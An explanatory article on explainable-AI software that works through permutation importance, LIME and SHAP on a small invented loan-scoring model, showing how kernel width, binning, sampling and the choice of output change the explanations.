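# LIME, SHAP and feature importance as the default in explainable-AI software

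## Explaining one prediction: the terms and a worked example

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research and software that aims to show how a machine-learning model arrived at its output. Most XAI software gives each of the model's inputs a number for how much it counted. The two best-known methods for computing these numbers are LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction, and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs using a rule from game theory. Demand for such tools grew as companies adopted models that predict well but that nobody can interpret. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, single out medicine and finance as fields where using such models is risky, because people there may act on decisions they do not fully understand.

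### A loan model small enough to check by hand

A model here is a function that takes in facts about a case and returns an output. Each fact, such as an applicant's income, is called a feature. The output is called a prediction even when it isn't about the future, such as a spam filter's label for an email. A training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the function until its outputs fit the known outcomes of past cases.

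Consider a lender whose model has three features: income, debt and tenure, which is the time an applicant has spent in the current job. Each feature takes the value 1 when it favours the applicant and 0 when it does not. So income is 1 for a high income, debt is 1 for a *low* debt, and tenure is 1 for a long one. The model computes

score = 30 + 20 × income + 30 × debt + 10 × tenure

and the lender refuses anyone who scores below 65.

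One applicant has low income, high debt and long tenure. The score is 30 + 0 + 0 + 10 = 40, and the lender refuses the loan. Among past applicants 80% had high income, 20% had low debt and 50% had long tenure, and the three features were independent, meaning that one gives no hint about another. The average score was therefore 30 + 20 × 0.8 + 30 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.5 = 57. With three yes-or-no features, only eight kinds of applicant are possible:

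| Income | Debt | Tenure | Score | Decision | Share of past applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | high | short | 30 | refuse | 8% |
| low | high | long | 40 | refuse | 8% |
| high | high | short | 50 | refuse | 32% |
| high | high | long | 60 | refuse | 32% |
| low | low | short | 60 | refuse | 2% |
| low | low | long | 70 | approve | 2% |
| high | low | short | 80 | approve | 8% |
| high | low | long | 90 | approve | 8% |

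The model is invented, and a real one would have many more features and less round numbers. But because the whole formula is visible, a reader can check any method's explanation of the refusal against it, which is rarely possible with the models people actually need explained.

### Why boosted trees and neural networks are hard to read

In the loan model, a high income adds 20 points, whatever else is true of the applicant. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, classes linear models like this one and decision trees as interpretable by design. A decision tree is a chain of questions about the features, such as whether income is above a certain amount, and each path through the questions ends in a prediction. A person can trace a small tree from top to bottom.

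Boosting gives that up in exchange for accuracy. A boosted model adds up the outputs of many trees, often hundreds. The algorithm grows them one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left. Income may appear in most of the trees, with a different cut-off each time and after a different set of earlier questions. The model has no single number for income like the 20 above, because the effect of a higher income depends on the rest of the record. (If each tree may ask only one question, the sum becomes fairly readable again, as *Methods Overview* points out, but the model can then no longer combine features.) The random forest, in which many trees vote on the answer, has the same problem. In *Random Forests* (2001), the paper that proposed the method, the statistician Leo Breiman called a forest of trees "impenetrable" to simple interpretation.

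A neural network passes the features through successive layers of multiplications by learned weights, with a non-linear step between layers. One prediction can take millions of multiplications. Each can be inspected, but no person could follow them all and work out a reason for the prediction.

### Explaining a model from the outside

A post hoc explanation is computed after training, for a model that was not built to be readable. Some post hoc methods need access to the model's internals and work for only one type of model. A model-agnostic method needs only the inputs and outputs, so it works on any model, including one whose owner keeps its internals secret. The common recipe, which *Methods Overview* calls SIPA, is to sample some records, intervene on them (for instance, by changing a value), get the model's predictions for the changed records and aggregate the results. According to lecture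 slides from LMU Munich, model-agnostic methods are also practical because developers try many types of model on the same problem before they know which one they will deploy, and they want an explanation method that works for any of them.

A local explanation is about one prediction, such as the score of 40, while a global explanation is about the model's behaviour as a whole. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model relies on postcodes needs a global explanation, and the refused applicant needs a local one. The two are easy to confuse because software tends to draw both as a bar chart with one bar for each feature.

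Explanations also differ in the kind of information they give. Some give each input feature a number for how much it counted, which is called feature importance or feature attribution. Usage of these terms varies a little. *Methods Overview* uses "feature importance" only for global rankings and calls LIME and SHAP attribution methods, while Bodria and colleagues list them under feature importance. The wider use is more common in software and is fine as long as it is clear whether a score is local or global.

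A refused applicant may care more about what would have changed the outcome. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input for which the model would have given the other result. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Software Development Lifecycle* (Arora, Girija and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rejected borrower who would have been approved with another $10,000 of income. The explanation leaves out features that need no change.

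Someone may instead want to know which other cases are relevant to this one. An example-based explanation can show past applicants similar to the current applicant, a typical approved applicant, or the training records that most influenced the prediction.

Bodria and colleagues illustrate all of these on tabular data with a model that predicts whether a person earns less or more than 50,000. Feature importance gives one value for each column of the table. For a person with less education who is predicted to earn less than 50,000, the counterfactual is a record with a master's degree and a prediction of "more". Their typical high earner is between 35 and 60 years old and has a college or master's degree.

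The kinds of explanation overlap. Arora and colleagues class counterfactuals as example-based methods because a counterfactual is itself a record. It is still useful to separate counterfactuals from similar cases, because people look at how a counterfactual differs from the original record and at how a similar case resembles it. Counterfactuals are also easier to verify than importance scores, since anyone with access to the model can enter the changed record and see whether the outcome changes. Molnar regards LIME and SHAP as a kind of model on top of the model, and *Methods Overview* therefore expresses doubt that they are suitable for justifying high-stakes decisions.

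### Permutation importance, the older global score

Feature importance is much older than LIME and SHAP. Breiman described one version in the same 2001 paper, as a first step towards understanding his forests, and it is still in wide use under the name of permutation importance. The idea is to shuffle one column of the data and measure how much worse the predictions become. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the manual of the Python machine-learning library, sets out the steps for any model:

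1. Measure the model's performance *s* on a table of records with known outcomes, for instance as the share of correct predictions.
2. Shuffle column *j*, so that each record receives somebody else's value for that feature, and leave every other column alone.
3. Measure the performance again. Repeat the shuffle *K* times and subtract the average result from *s*.

$$i_j = s - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_{k,j}$$

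The shuffled column contains the same values as before but has lost its connection with the outcome, so performance falls if the model relied on it. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines a closely related measure, "model reliance", as the model's error with the feature shuffled divided by its error with the feature intact. A value of 2 means that shuffling doubles the error, and a value of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature.

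Breiman tried the method on a random forest that classified 435 members of Congress as Republicans or Democrats from 16 votes each. Shuffling the values of one vote tripled the error. A new forest trained on only that vote had an error rate of 4.3%, about the same as the forest trained on all 16.

This example assumes that the loan model is always right about who repays. Shuffling the income column gives an applicant a different value 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.2 for a high income turning low, and the same for the reverse). A different income changes the decision only for the 10% of applicants with low debt and short tenure, so accuracy drops by 0.32 × 0.10, or 3.2 percentage points. The same calculation gives drops of 28.8 points for debt and 2.0 for tenure.

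These figures depend on using accuracy as the metric. If the metric is instead the squared error of the score, with the original score treated as the correct value, the importances are 128 for income, 288 for debt and 50 for tenure. The order is the same, but income's importance is now almost half of debt's, up from a ninth. According to scikit-learn, the choice of metric can matter a great deal when one outcome is much rarer than the other, and this lender approves only 18% of applicants.

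Correlated features cause a worse problem, though not in the loan model, whose features are independent. When two columns carry much the same information, the model can still get it from one when the other is shuffled, so both look unimportant. In scikit-learn's demonstration with breast cancer data, a naive reading of the scores would be that no feature matters. The shuffled records themselves are also a problem. *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models* (2018) formally defines the shuffled feature as having its old distribution but being independent of everything else, including the other features. Shuffling ages in a real loan file would therefore produce some 20-year-olds with thirty years in their jobs. The training data contained no such people, so the model's outputs for them are unreliable. *TRIP* (2025) proposes a statistical test for how far this extrapolation distorts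 the scores, and notes that SHAP, the more widely used method, also evaluates the model on newly created data points.

Even a sound permutation score describes a single model rather than the world. Fisher and colleagues stress that several models can predict almost equally well while relying on different features, so they compute the highest and lowest reliance on a feature across all the good models of a given type. Global scores like these suit questions such as whether COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, depends mainly on race or sex. Fisher and colleagues could not look inside COMPAS, so they used this method on models that reproduced its scores fairly accurately, and concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors.

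Feature importance cannot explain one person's refusal. The importances of 28.8, 3.2 and 2.0 describe the whole model, so they are the same for every applicant, whether the score is 40 or 90. Someone with low income, low debt and short tenure scores 60, and the lender refuses that person too. Debt still ranks first, although it was the only feature in the applicant's favour. A large importance means that the model is less accurate without the feature, but it does not show whether the feature raised or lowered anyone's score.

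Permutation importance can also be computed for a single case, so averaging over the population is only part of the difficulty. Lecture slides on the site of CUSO, a network of universities in western Switzerland, describe how to do this for random forests. They take the trees that did not train on a given case and compare their error rate on that case before and after shuffling a variable's values. In the slides' example, the error rises from 10% to 11% for one variable and to 35% for another. This measure is local, but calculating the error still requires a true outcome. A refused applicant has none, because the lender never made the loan and nobody will find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. *Model Interpretation*, a chapter of the handbook for the R machine-learning library mlr3, also distinguishes methods that rely on measuring performance from methods, including Shapley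 values, that use only the predictions. Only the second kind works for the refused applicant, because the lender has to explain the score of 40 whether or not it was right.

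## LIME: a simple model fitted around one prediction

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is one of the methods that need only a model's predictions. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Knab, Marton and colleagues surveyed its variants in *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) and counted 21,343 papers citing LIME as of January 2025.

A complex model can behave simply near one case, much as a short piece of a curve looks straight. LIME therefore fits a linear model to the complex model's outputs for cases similar to the one in question, rather than trying to imitate the whole model. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. A simple model that imitates a complex one, as this linear model does, is called a surrogate model.

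### From altered copies to coefficients

The algorithm has six steps:

1. Describe the case as a list of components that a person can understand, such as the words of an email or the columns of a loan file.
2. Make a large number of altered copies, each of which keeps some components and changes others.
3. Run the complex model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is higher the closer the copy is to the original.
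5. Fit a linear model with few terms to the outputs, so that errors on heavily weighted copies count most.
6. Report the coefficients.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimisation:

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here *x* is the case to explain, *f* is the complex model, and *G* is a family of simple models from which LIME picks one, *g*. The proximity kernel π<sub>x</sub> turns closeness to *x* into a weight. The loss 𝓛 measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near *x*, Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity, and ξ(*x*) is the resulting explanation. There is a trade-off between 𝓛 and Ω, because a simple model with more terms can imitate *f* better but is harder to read.

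For linear surrogates, the loss and the kernel are

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where *z* is an altered copy, *z′* is the same copy as a list of ones (component kept) and zeros (component changed), *D* is a distance and σ is the kernel width. A small σ makes the weights fall off quickly, so that only near-identical copies count. KernelSHAP, a way of computing SHAP values, fits the same kind of weighted regression with a different kernel.

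The paper sets the penalty Ω to zero if the surrogate uses at most *K* components and to infinity if it uses more. Finding the best *K* components exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues approximate them with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero. They then fit the coefficients of the chosen components by ordinary least squares.

### Words, patches of an image and columns of a table

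The components can differ from the features the model uses. A text classifier may turn words into vectors of numbers that mean nothing to a person, but LIME can delete words from the text and measure how the output changes. In images, it greys out superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The choice of components limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No patch is responsible for that label, so an explanation made of patches cannot show the reason for it.

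Tables are harder to handle than text because they have no obvious equivalent of deleting a word. A loan applicant, for example, always has some income. The software instead checks whether each value in an altered copy matches the original. It sorts numerical values into quartiles, four bins that each hold a quarter of the training records, and counts two values as matching if they fall in the same quartile. According to the package's tutorial on nbviewer, the explainer also computes the mean and standard deviation of each numerical column and the frequency of each value in each categorical column. It uses these statistics to generate the altered values.

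The documentation of the LIME package for Python gives these defaults:

| | Tables | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | column | word | superpixel |
| Altered copies | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Distance | Euclidean | cosine | cosine |
| Kernel width | 0.75 × √(number of columns) | 25 | 0.25 |

By default, the package shows at most ten features in an explanation for tabular data. It uses ridge regression instead of least squares, which shrinks all coefficients slightly towards zero. It also draws numerical values from a normal distribution centred on the average of the training data rather than on the applicant, so the copies are spread across the data and only the weights make the explanation local.

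### The refused applicant

For the refused applicant, the three components are "low income, like the applicant", "high debt, like the applicant" and "long tenure, like the applicant". A copy that differs from the applicant in all three has high income, low debt and short tenure, and it scores 80. Fitting a linear model to the scores of the copies gives

score ≈ 80 − 20 × (same income) − 30 × (same debt) + 10 × (same tenure)

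which is 40 for the applicant. Debt ranks first, income second, and tenure is the only feature in the applicant's favour. The ridge penalty moves these numbers very little, by roughly a tenth of a point for debt. Unlike permutation importance, the result shows direction and belongs to this applicant, since for someone with low debt the sign of the debt coefficient would be positive.

LIME does well here because the score is linear. The decision to approve or refuse is not linear, and the applicant probably cares about the decision. Suppose the lender codes approval as 1 and refusal as 0 and runs LIME on those values. The package's default width for three columns is 1.3. With that width, the paper's kernel gives a weight of 0.55 to a copy with one change, 0.31 to a copy with two and 0.17 to a copy with three. If the number of copies is very large, the coefficients are −0.889 for debt, −0.043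 for income and +0.038 for tenure.

Income therefore has two thirds of debt's weight in the explanation of the score, but only about a twentieth in the explanation of the decision. A high income alone would raise the applicant's score from 40 to 60, which is still a refusal, while low debt alone would raise it to 70, enough to get the loan. Both explanations are right, so anyone reading a LIME chart needs to know which output it explains.

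### The tests with people in 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues first checked LIME on models they could read. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to use at most ten words for any one book or DVD review, and LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those words on average. They then ran three experiments with people, which provided much of the support for the method.

In one LIME experiment, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk chose between two classifiers that sorted texts into "Christianity" and "atheism". The training data came from internet newsgroups and contained many accidental clues to the class. The word "Posting", part of the message headers, appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A classifier trained on the raw posts was right on 94.0% of held-out posts but on only 57.3% of a new collection of web pages about the two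 subjects. One trained on cleaned data scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Anyone choosing by accuracy on the held-out posts would therefore have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

The workers saw explanations from both classifiers side by side, with six words per explanation and at most six documents. The explanations came either from LIME or from a simpler "greedy" method that removes the most influential words until the prediction flips. The documents were either random or chosen by SP-LIME's "submodular pick" algorithm to cover many important words with little repetition. Each of the four combinations had 100 people, and in all four, people mostly identified the better classifier. They did better with LIME than with the greedy method, and better with chosen documents than with random ones. No group saw the documents without explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how much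 explanations helped compared with having none.

Another group of workers tried to repair the worse classifier by marking words for deletion. Ten people began, five new people continued from each of the ten resulting classifiers, and five more continued from each of those, which made 250 classifiers by the end. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers had no training in machine learning and never saw those pages. Each round took a person 3.6 minutes on average.

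The husky and wolf test is the best known of the three. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, asked whether they trusted it, and then repeated the questions with LIME's explanations added.

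| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but the group was small and there was no comparison group that looked at the same photographs twice. LIME is also well suited to revealing this fault, since snow fills whole patches of an image. The experiment is good evidence that LIME can expose a crude shortcut to people who know what a shortcut is. It did not test whether LIME helps a refused borrower understand the reason for the refusal.

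### Kernel width and bins

The loan decision shows how much depends on the kernel width. These are the coefficients for the same applicant and the same model, again for a very large number of copies and without the ridge penalty:

| Kernel width | Income | Debt | Tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | −0.006 | −0.914 | +0.024 |
| 1.0 | −0.023 | −0.891 | +0.034 |
| 1.3 (default) | −0.043 | −0.889 | +0.038 |
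| unlimited (all copies weigh the same) | −0.100 | −0.900 | +0.040 |

Debt clearly ranks first at every width. Income and tenure swap ranks at a width of about 1.2, just below the default. There is no single correct width, because nothing in the applicant's file determines how far "near" extends. The default has also changed over time. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lime* lists an early version that began to scale the width with the number of columns.

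The package returns a measure of fit, R², which is the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. For the loan decision at the default width, R² is 0.88. That would reassure most users, but it does not show how easily the order of income and tenure can change.

Binning can also hide a feature's effect or reverse its sign. For example, a model's score might rise by one point for every extra thousand of income, with average incomes of 20, 35, 45 and 80 thousand in the four quartiles. For an applicant in the third quartile, the copies in the same bin have an average income of 45 thousand. So do the copies in the other three bins combined, because some are poorer and some are richer. If all copies have the same weight, LIME's coefficient for income is zero, although income drives the score. If the top quartile's average were 110 thousand, the coefficient would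 be −10, as if income counted against the applicant.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) worked out the general theory in *Explaining the Explainer*. They took a linear model with slope *a<sub>j</sub>* for feature *j*, assumed normally distributed data and no penalty, and derived the coefficient that LIME approaches as the number of copies grows:

$$\beta_j = \frac{-a_j\,\theta_j}{\alpha_j\,(1-\alpha_j)}$$

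Here α<sub>j</sub> is the weighted share of copies that fall in the applicant's own bin, and θ<sub>j</sub> depends on where the edges of that bin lie relative to the centre of the weighted copies. The coefficient is proportional to the slope, so a feature that the model ignores gets zero. But θ<sub>j</sub> is zero when the bin's two edges are equally far from the centre, and then the coefficient is also zero, however steep the slope. Widening the kernel moves the centre away from the applicant and towards the average of the data. A change of width can therefore remove an important feature from the explanation even though the model has not changed.

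Garreau and von Luxburg also describe the problems with extreme kernel widths. If the kernel is very wide, LIME fits a straight line to the whole model, which fails if the model is complicated. A very narrow kernel leaves only copies in the same bins as the applicant, so there are no differences to fit the surrogate to.

LIME needs no quartiles for text and images, and the theoretical results there are somewhat more favorable. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) shows that LIME for text gives meaningful coefficients for linear models and simple decision trees. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that, for smooth models, LIME's image coefficients resemble integrated gradients summed over each superpixel. Integrated gradients is a method for neural networks that adds up the model's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a reference image to the real one. The rough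 agreement between two such different methods is some evidence that LIME picks up a real property of the model.

### Different answers from the same case

LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same applicant can give different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the method was "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it gives distant copies low weights. Later authors mostly disagree. Knab and colleagues list stability as one of the five main problems in the literature on LIME, along with locality, fidelity, interpretability and efficiency. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues still describe LIME as sensitive to sampling noise in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026).

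LIME's explanation can depend heavily on the number of copies. The LIME function in Captum, an explanation library for neural networks, uses 50 by default, according to its documentation, while the original package uses 5,000. Suppose the lender used 50 for the loan decision. Applicants with low debt are refused only if they also have low income and short tenure, and such applicants make up 2% of the copies on average. The chance that none of the 50 copies is of this kind is 0.98 to the power of 50, or 36%. In those runs, low debt and approval always go together, so LIME gives all the weight to debt and none to income or tenure. In the other runs, it usually gives income some weight.

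With 5,000 copies, about 100 are of this kind, and income's coefficient of −0.043 varies by only about 0.004 from run to run. This fits a bound by Garreau and von Luxburg, in which the sampling error falls with the square root of the number of copies, so a hundred times as many copies make the error ten times smaller. But three yes-or-no features allow only eight kinds of applicant. With twenty features there are more than a million kinds, and 5,000 copies leave nearly all of them untried.

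Small differences between cases can also change the explanation. Bodria and colleagues measure stability as the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input, over a neighbourhood of similar cases. Quartiles make this ratio hard to control. Two applicants with nearly identical files may have incomes just either side of a quartile boundary, so "same income" means a different range for each of them.

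Many of the copies also don't resemble anyone who has ever applied. The package draws each column separately, so it creates the same kind of impossible records as permutation importance, and it fits the surrogate to the model's outputs for them. For text, the copies are sentences with random words missing. The loan model doesn't have this problem because all eight kinds of applicant exist.

### Remedies and their limits

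The simplest way to reduce the variation between runs is to draw more copies, but this requires more calls to the model, which can be slow. In 2016, explaining a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees took under 3 seconds on a laptop, while explaining a large neural network's prediction for an image took about 10 minutes. Drawing more copies doesn't remove the effect of the kernel width or the bins, because it only brings the result closer to the coefficients that those settings imply.

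Users can also fix the package's random seed, the number from which it generates its random draws, so that every run gives the same explanation. This is useful for records, but another seed might have given a different explanation, and the person who receives the result has no way of knowing that.

*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili and colleagues, 2021) describes an open-source library for Java and Python that changes how LIME samples. Its version of LIME does not need the training data and varies each number around the applicant's value, with a standard deviation of 1% of that value, which avoids many of the absurd copies. It also discards any copy whose proximity weight is below 0.8, instead of keeping it with a low weight.

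Copies this close to the original may all get the same decision, and a linear fit to identical outputs gives every feature a coefficient of zero. The library therefore checks whether more than 10% of the copies have the positive outcome. If not, it draws twice as many and changes at least one more feature in each. This check catches the problem of identical outputs, but it would miss the failure with 50 copies in the loan example, where about 18% of the copies are approved whether or not they include the decisive 2%.

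Other variants, including S-LIME (for "stabilized") and *GLIME* (2023), are also designed to make the explanations more stable. Knab and colleagues warn that the problems are linked, so a more local explanation can take longer to compute. Every variant still requires a choice of neighbourhood, because a local explanation has to define what counts as local. For important decisions, a sensible precaution is to repeat the run with several seeds and widths and report only the part of the ranking that stays the same, which for the refused applicant would be debt in first place.

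### A package without a release since 2020

LIME has been on PyPI, the index from which most people install Python packages, since March 2016, but users who install it today get version 0.2.0.1, which dates from June 26, 2020. A copy of piwheels' *lime* page from June 2026 lists that version as the latest. Some work continued on GitHub after that release. According to Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, the repository last changed in July 2024, and there was no activity on reported issues in the 90 days before August 11, 2025. The project had 124 open issues, and its owner had not archived it.

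The *lime* package is still widely used. DepScope's page for it showed about 112,700 downloads a week in May 2026, though some of these were by automated systems rather than people. The package still has the quartile bins, kernel width and sampling method it had in 2020, and the remedies researchers have published since then are available only in other software.

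## SHAP: dividing a prediction among its features

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) starts from properties that a fair division of a prediction should have. These properties determine the weights in the calculation, so SHAP, unlike LIME, does not require choosing a kernel width.

The rule comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a group earns among members who contribute unequally. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) traces its use for individual predictions to work by Štrumbelj and Kononenko from 2010. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the name SHAP, along with a faster way to estimate Shapley values and an open-source package.

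### Averaging over the orders of joining

If the members of a group arrive one at a time, each can be paid the amount by which their arrival raises the group's earnings. This payment may depend on who is already there. A member's Shapley value is their average payment over every possible order of arrival.

In an explanation, the features are the members, and a feature joins when its value becomes known. The amount to divide is the difference between the model's prediction for this applicant and its average prediction. For a model with *M* features, which together form the set *N*, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

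$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

*S* is the set of features already known. The value function *v*(*S*) is the model's expected output when only those features are known, so the bracket is the change in expected output when feature *i* also becomes known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With three features, the fraction is 1/3 when *S* is empty or contains both other features, and 1/6 when *S* contains one of them.

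SHAP software usually computes *v*(*S*) by keeping the known features at the applicant's values and filling in the others from a set of past records, called the background data. It runs the model on each completed record and averages the outputs.

For the refused applicant, the background data are the lender's past applicants. With no features known, the expected score is the average of 57. Income contributes 16 points to that average, because 80% of applicants get the 20 points for a high income. Learning that this applicant's income is low removes the 16 points. Learning that the debt is high removes 6, and learning that the tenure is long adds 5:

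57 − 16 − 6 + 5 = 40

The order in which features are added makes no difference here. For any linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average: φ<sub>j</sub> = w<sub>j</sub>(x<sub>j</sub> − E[x<sub>j</sub>]).

Income ranks first, although debt has the larger coefficient and ranked first under LIME. Four in five applicants have high debt, so it does little to set this applicant apart from the average. A low income is much rarer. According to Aas and colleagues, Shapley values explain the difference from the global average, while LIME explains the difference from an average over similar cases.

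The order starts to matter when features interact. Suppose the lender adds a bonus of 20 points for having both a high income and low debt:

score = 30 + 20 × income + 30 × debt + 10 × tenure + 20 × income × debt

The applicant does not get the bonus and still scores 40. But 16% of past applicants do get it, so the average rises by 3.2 points to 60.2. Either a low income or a high debt is enough to rule the bonus out. Whichever of the two becomes known first therefore takes the whole loss of 3.2:

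| | Income | Debt | Tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income known before debt (3 of the 6 orders) | −19.2 | −6.0 | +5.0 |
| Debt known before income (3 of the 6 orders) | −16.0 | −9.2 | +5.0 |
| Average (SHAP values) | −17.6 | −7.6 | +5.0 |

Compared with the model without the bonus, income and debt each take a further −1.6.

### What the uniqueness theorem proves

Shapley values are the only way of dividing the total that has all four of these properties:

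- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average.
- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every group get the same value.
- **Dummy:** a feature that adds nothing to any group gets zero.
- **Additivity:** the values for the sum of two value functions are the sums of the values for each.

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) outlines a proof that starts with simple games in which a certain group earns one point if all its members are present and nothing otherwise. Efficiency, symmetry and dummy allow only one division of that point: equal shares for the group's members and zero for everyone else. Any value function is a weighted sum of such games, so additivity then determines its division too. The lender's bonus breaks down into −3.2 for income alone, −3.2 for debt alone and +3.2 for the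 two together, since the applicant can lose the bonus only once. Income's share is its own −3.2 plus half of the joint +3.2, which gives −1.6, as before.

Lundberg and Lee started from a different list of properties. Local accuracy is another name for efficiency, and missingness gives zero to features absent from the input. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are known, that feature's value does not fall. They claimed that these three properties were enough to determine the values and that symmetry was redundant.

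That claim is wrong. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) points out that an explanation can use one fixed order of features for everyone and still have all three properties. With income always first, the applicant's values would be −19.2, −6 and +5. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) also gives a counterexample, and proves the theorem with symmetry restored as a condition. The mistake does not change any SHAP values, because they already satisfy symmetry.

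A more important limit is that the theorem takes the value function *v* as given. It shows how to divide the changes in *v*, but not how a model should treat features whose values are unknown. Sundararajan and Najmi list several methods that apply Shapley's formula to different value functions and produce very different explanations. In their view, the uniqueness result is therefore no reason to prefer any one of these methods.

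Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit in the same way. In one story, three men answered five, four and zero questions correctly and earned $5 together because their pay depended on the best score among them. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. In another, a sickness score was 5 for either fever or cough alone but only 2 for both. The most common answers among the 52 people given the first story and the 30 given the second agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods tested, including LIME. The tests support the way SHAP divides credit, but the participants knew the complete rule, so the results do not show that SHAP helps anyone understand a model whose rule is hidden.

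### KernelSHAP: a regression with a different kernel

Exact calculation soon becomes too slow, because each additional feature doubles the number of groups. Three features form eight groups, twenty form about a million, and thirty form about a billion. Aas and colleagues put the practical limit at around ten features.

KernelSHAP is Lundberg and Lee's way of estimating the values for any model. They showed that Shapley values solve a weighted regression of the same form as LIME's:

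$$\min_{\phi}\; \sum_{S \subseteq N} \pi(S)\Big(v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Big)^2, \qquad \pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

The kernel π is infinite when no features or all features are known. This forces φ<sub>0</sub> to equal the average prediction and the sum of the terms to equal the applicant's prediction. Between these extremes, the weight is largest for very small and very large groups. With ten features, a group of one or nine has 70 times the weight of a group of five. A group of one shows what a feature does alone, and a group of nine shows what the missing feature adds to the others. LIME's weights instead keep falling as a copy differs from the original in more ways.

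With three features, all six groups between the extremes have the same weight. For the loan model with the bonus, the regression gives:

| Known features | Expected score *v*(*S*) | Fitted by the regression |
|---|---|---|
| none | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| income | 41.0 | 42.6 |
| debt | 51.0 | 52.6 |
| tenure | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| income, debt | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| income, tenure | 46.0 | 47.6 |
| debt, tenure | 56.0 | 57.6 |
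| all three | 40.0 | 40.0 |

The fit is imperfect because a sum of separate effects has no term for the bonus. The best fit under this kernel has coefficients −17.6, −7.6 and +5, which are the Shapley values.

For larger models, KernelSHAP works on a sample of groups:

1. Draw groups at random, with probabilities that follow the kernel.
2. For each group, complete the applicant's known values with values from the background records.
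3. Run the model on the completed records and average the outputs to estimate *v*(*S*).
4. Fit the regression to these estimates, while keeping the two extremes exact.

A run with 2,000 groups and 100 background records needs 200,000 predictions to explain one applicant. The matrix calculation for the sampled groups is the same for every applicant, so it can be reused. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on two decision trees, KernelSHAP gave more accurate estimates than the earlier method of sampling orders for the same number of model evaluations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the estimates still have both bias and variance. Two runs can therefore give the same applicant slightly different values.

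### TreeSHAP: following both branches

Decision trees allow an exact calculation of SHAP values without sampling. The lender's decisions, for example, fit into a small tree. The first split is on debt, and the lender refuses anyone whose debt is not low. The next split is on income. Of the remaining applicants, the lender approves everyone with a high income, and those with a low income only if their tenure is long.

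An algorithm finds *v*(*S*) by moving down the tree. It follows the applicant's answer when a question is about a known feature, and otherwise follows both branches, weighting each by the share of training records that took it. If only the applicant's long tenure is known, 20% of the weight goes to low debt and all of that 20% ends in approval, so the expected approval rate is 0.20. If only the low income is known, half of that 20% ends in approval, so the rate is 0.10.

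Repeating this for all eight groups divides the gap between the average approval rate of 18% and the applicant's refusal among the features. Debt gets −0.177, income −0.027 and tenure +0.023. As with LIME, explaining the decision instead of the score shifts nearly all the weight to debt. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that explanations of a model's probability, its log odds and its final decision conflicted in the same way, and could differ even in the sign of a feature's value.

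TreeSHAP is fast partly because SHAP values are additive, so it can explain each tree of a boosted model separately and add up the results. Within a tree, only the features on the path to a leaf affect that leaf's contribution. A leaf six questions deep therefore involves at most six features and 64 groups of them, however many features the model has. TreeSHAP also avoids listing those groups, so the work per leaf grows with the square of the depth instead of doubling at each level.

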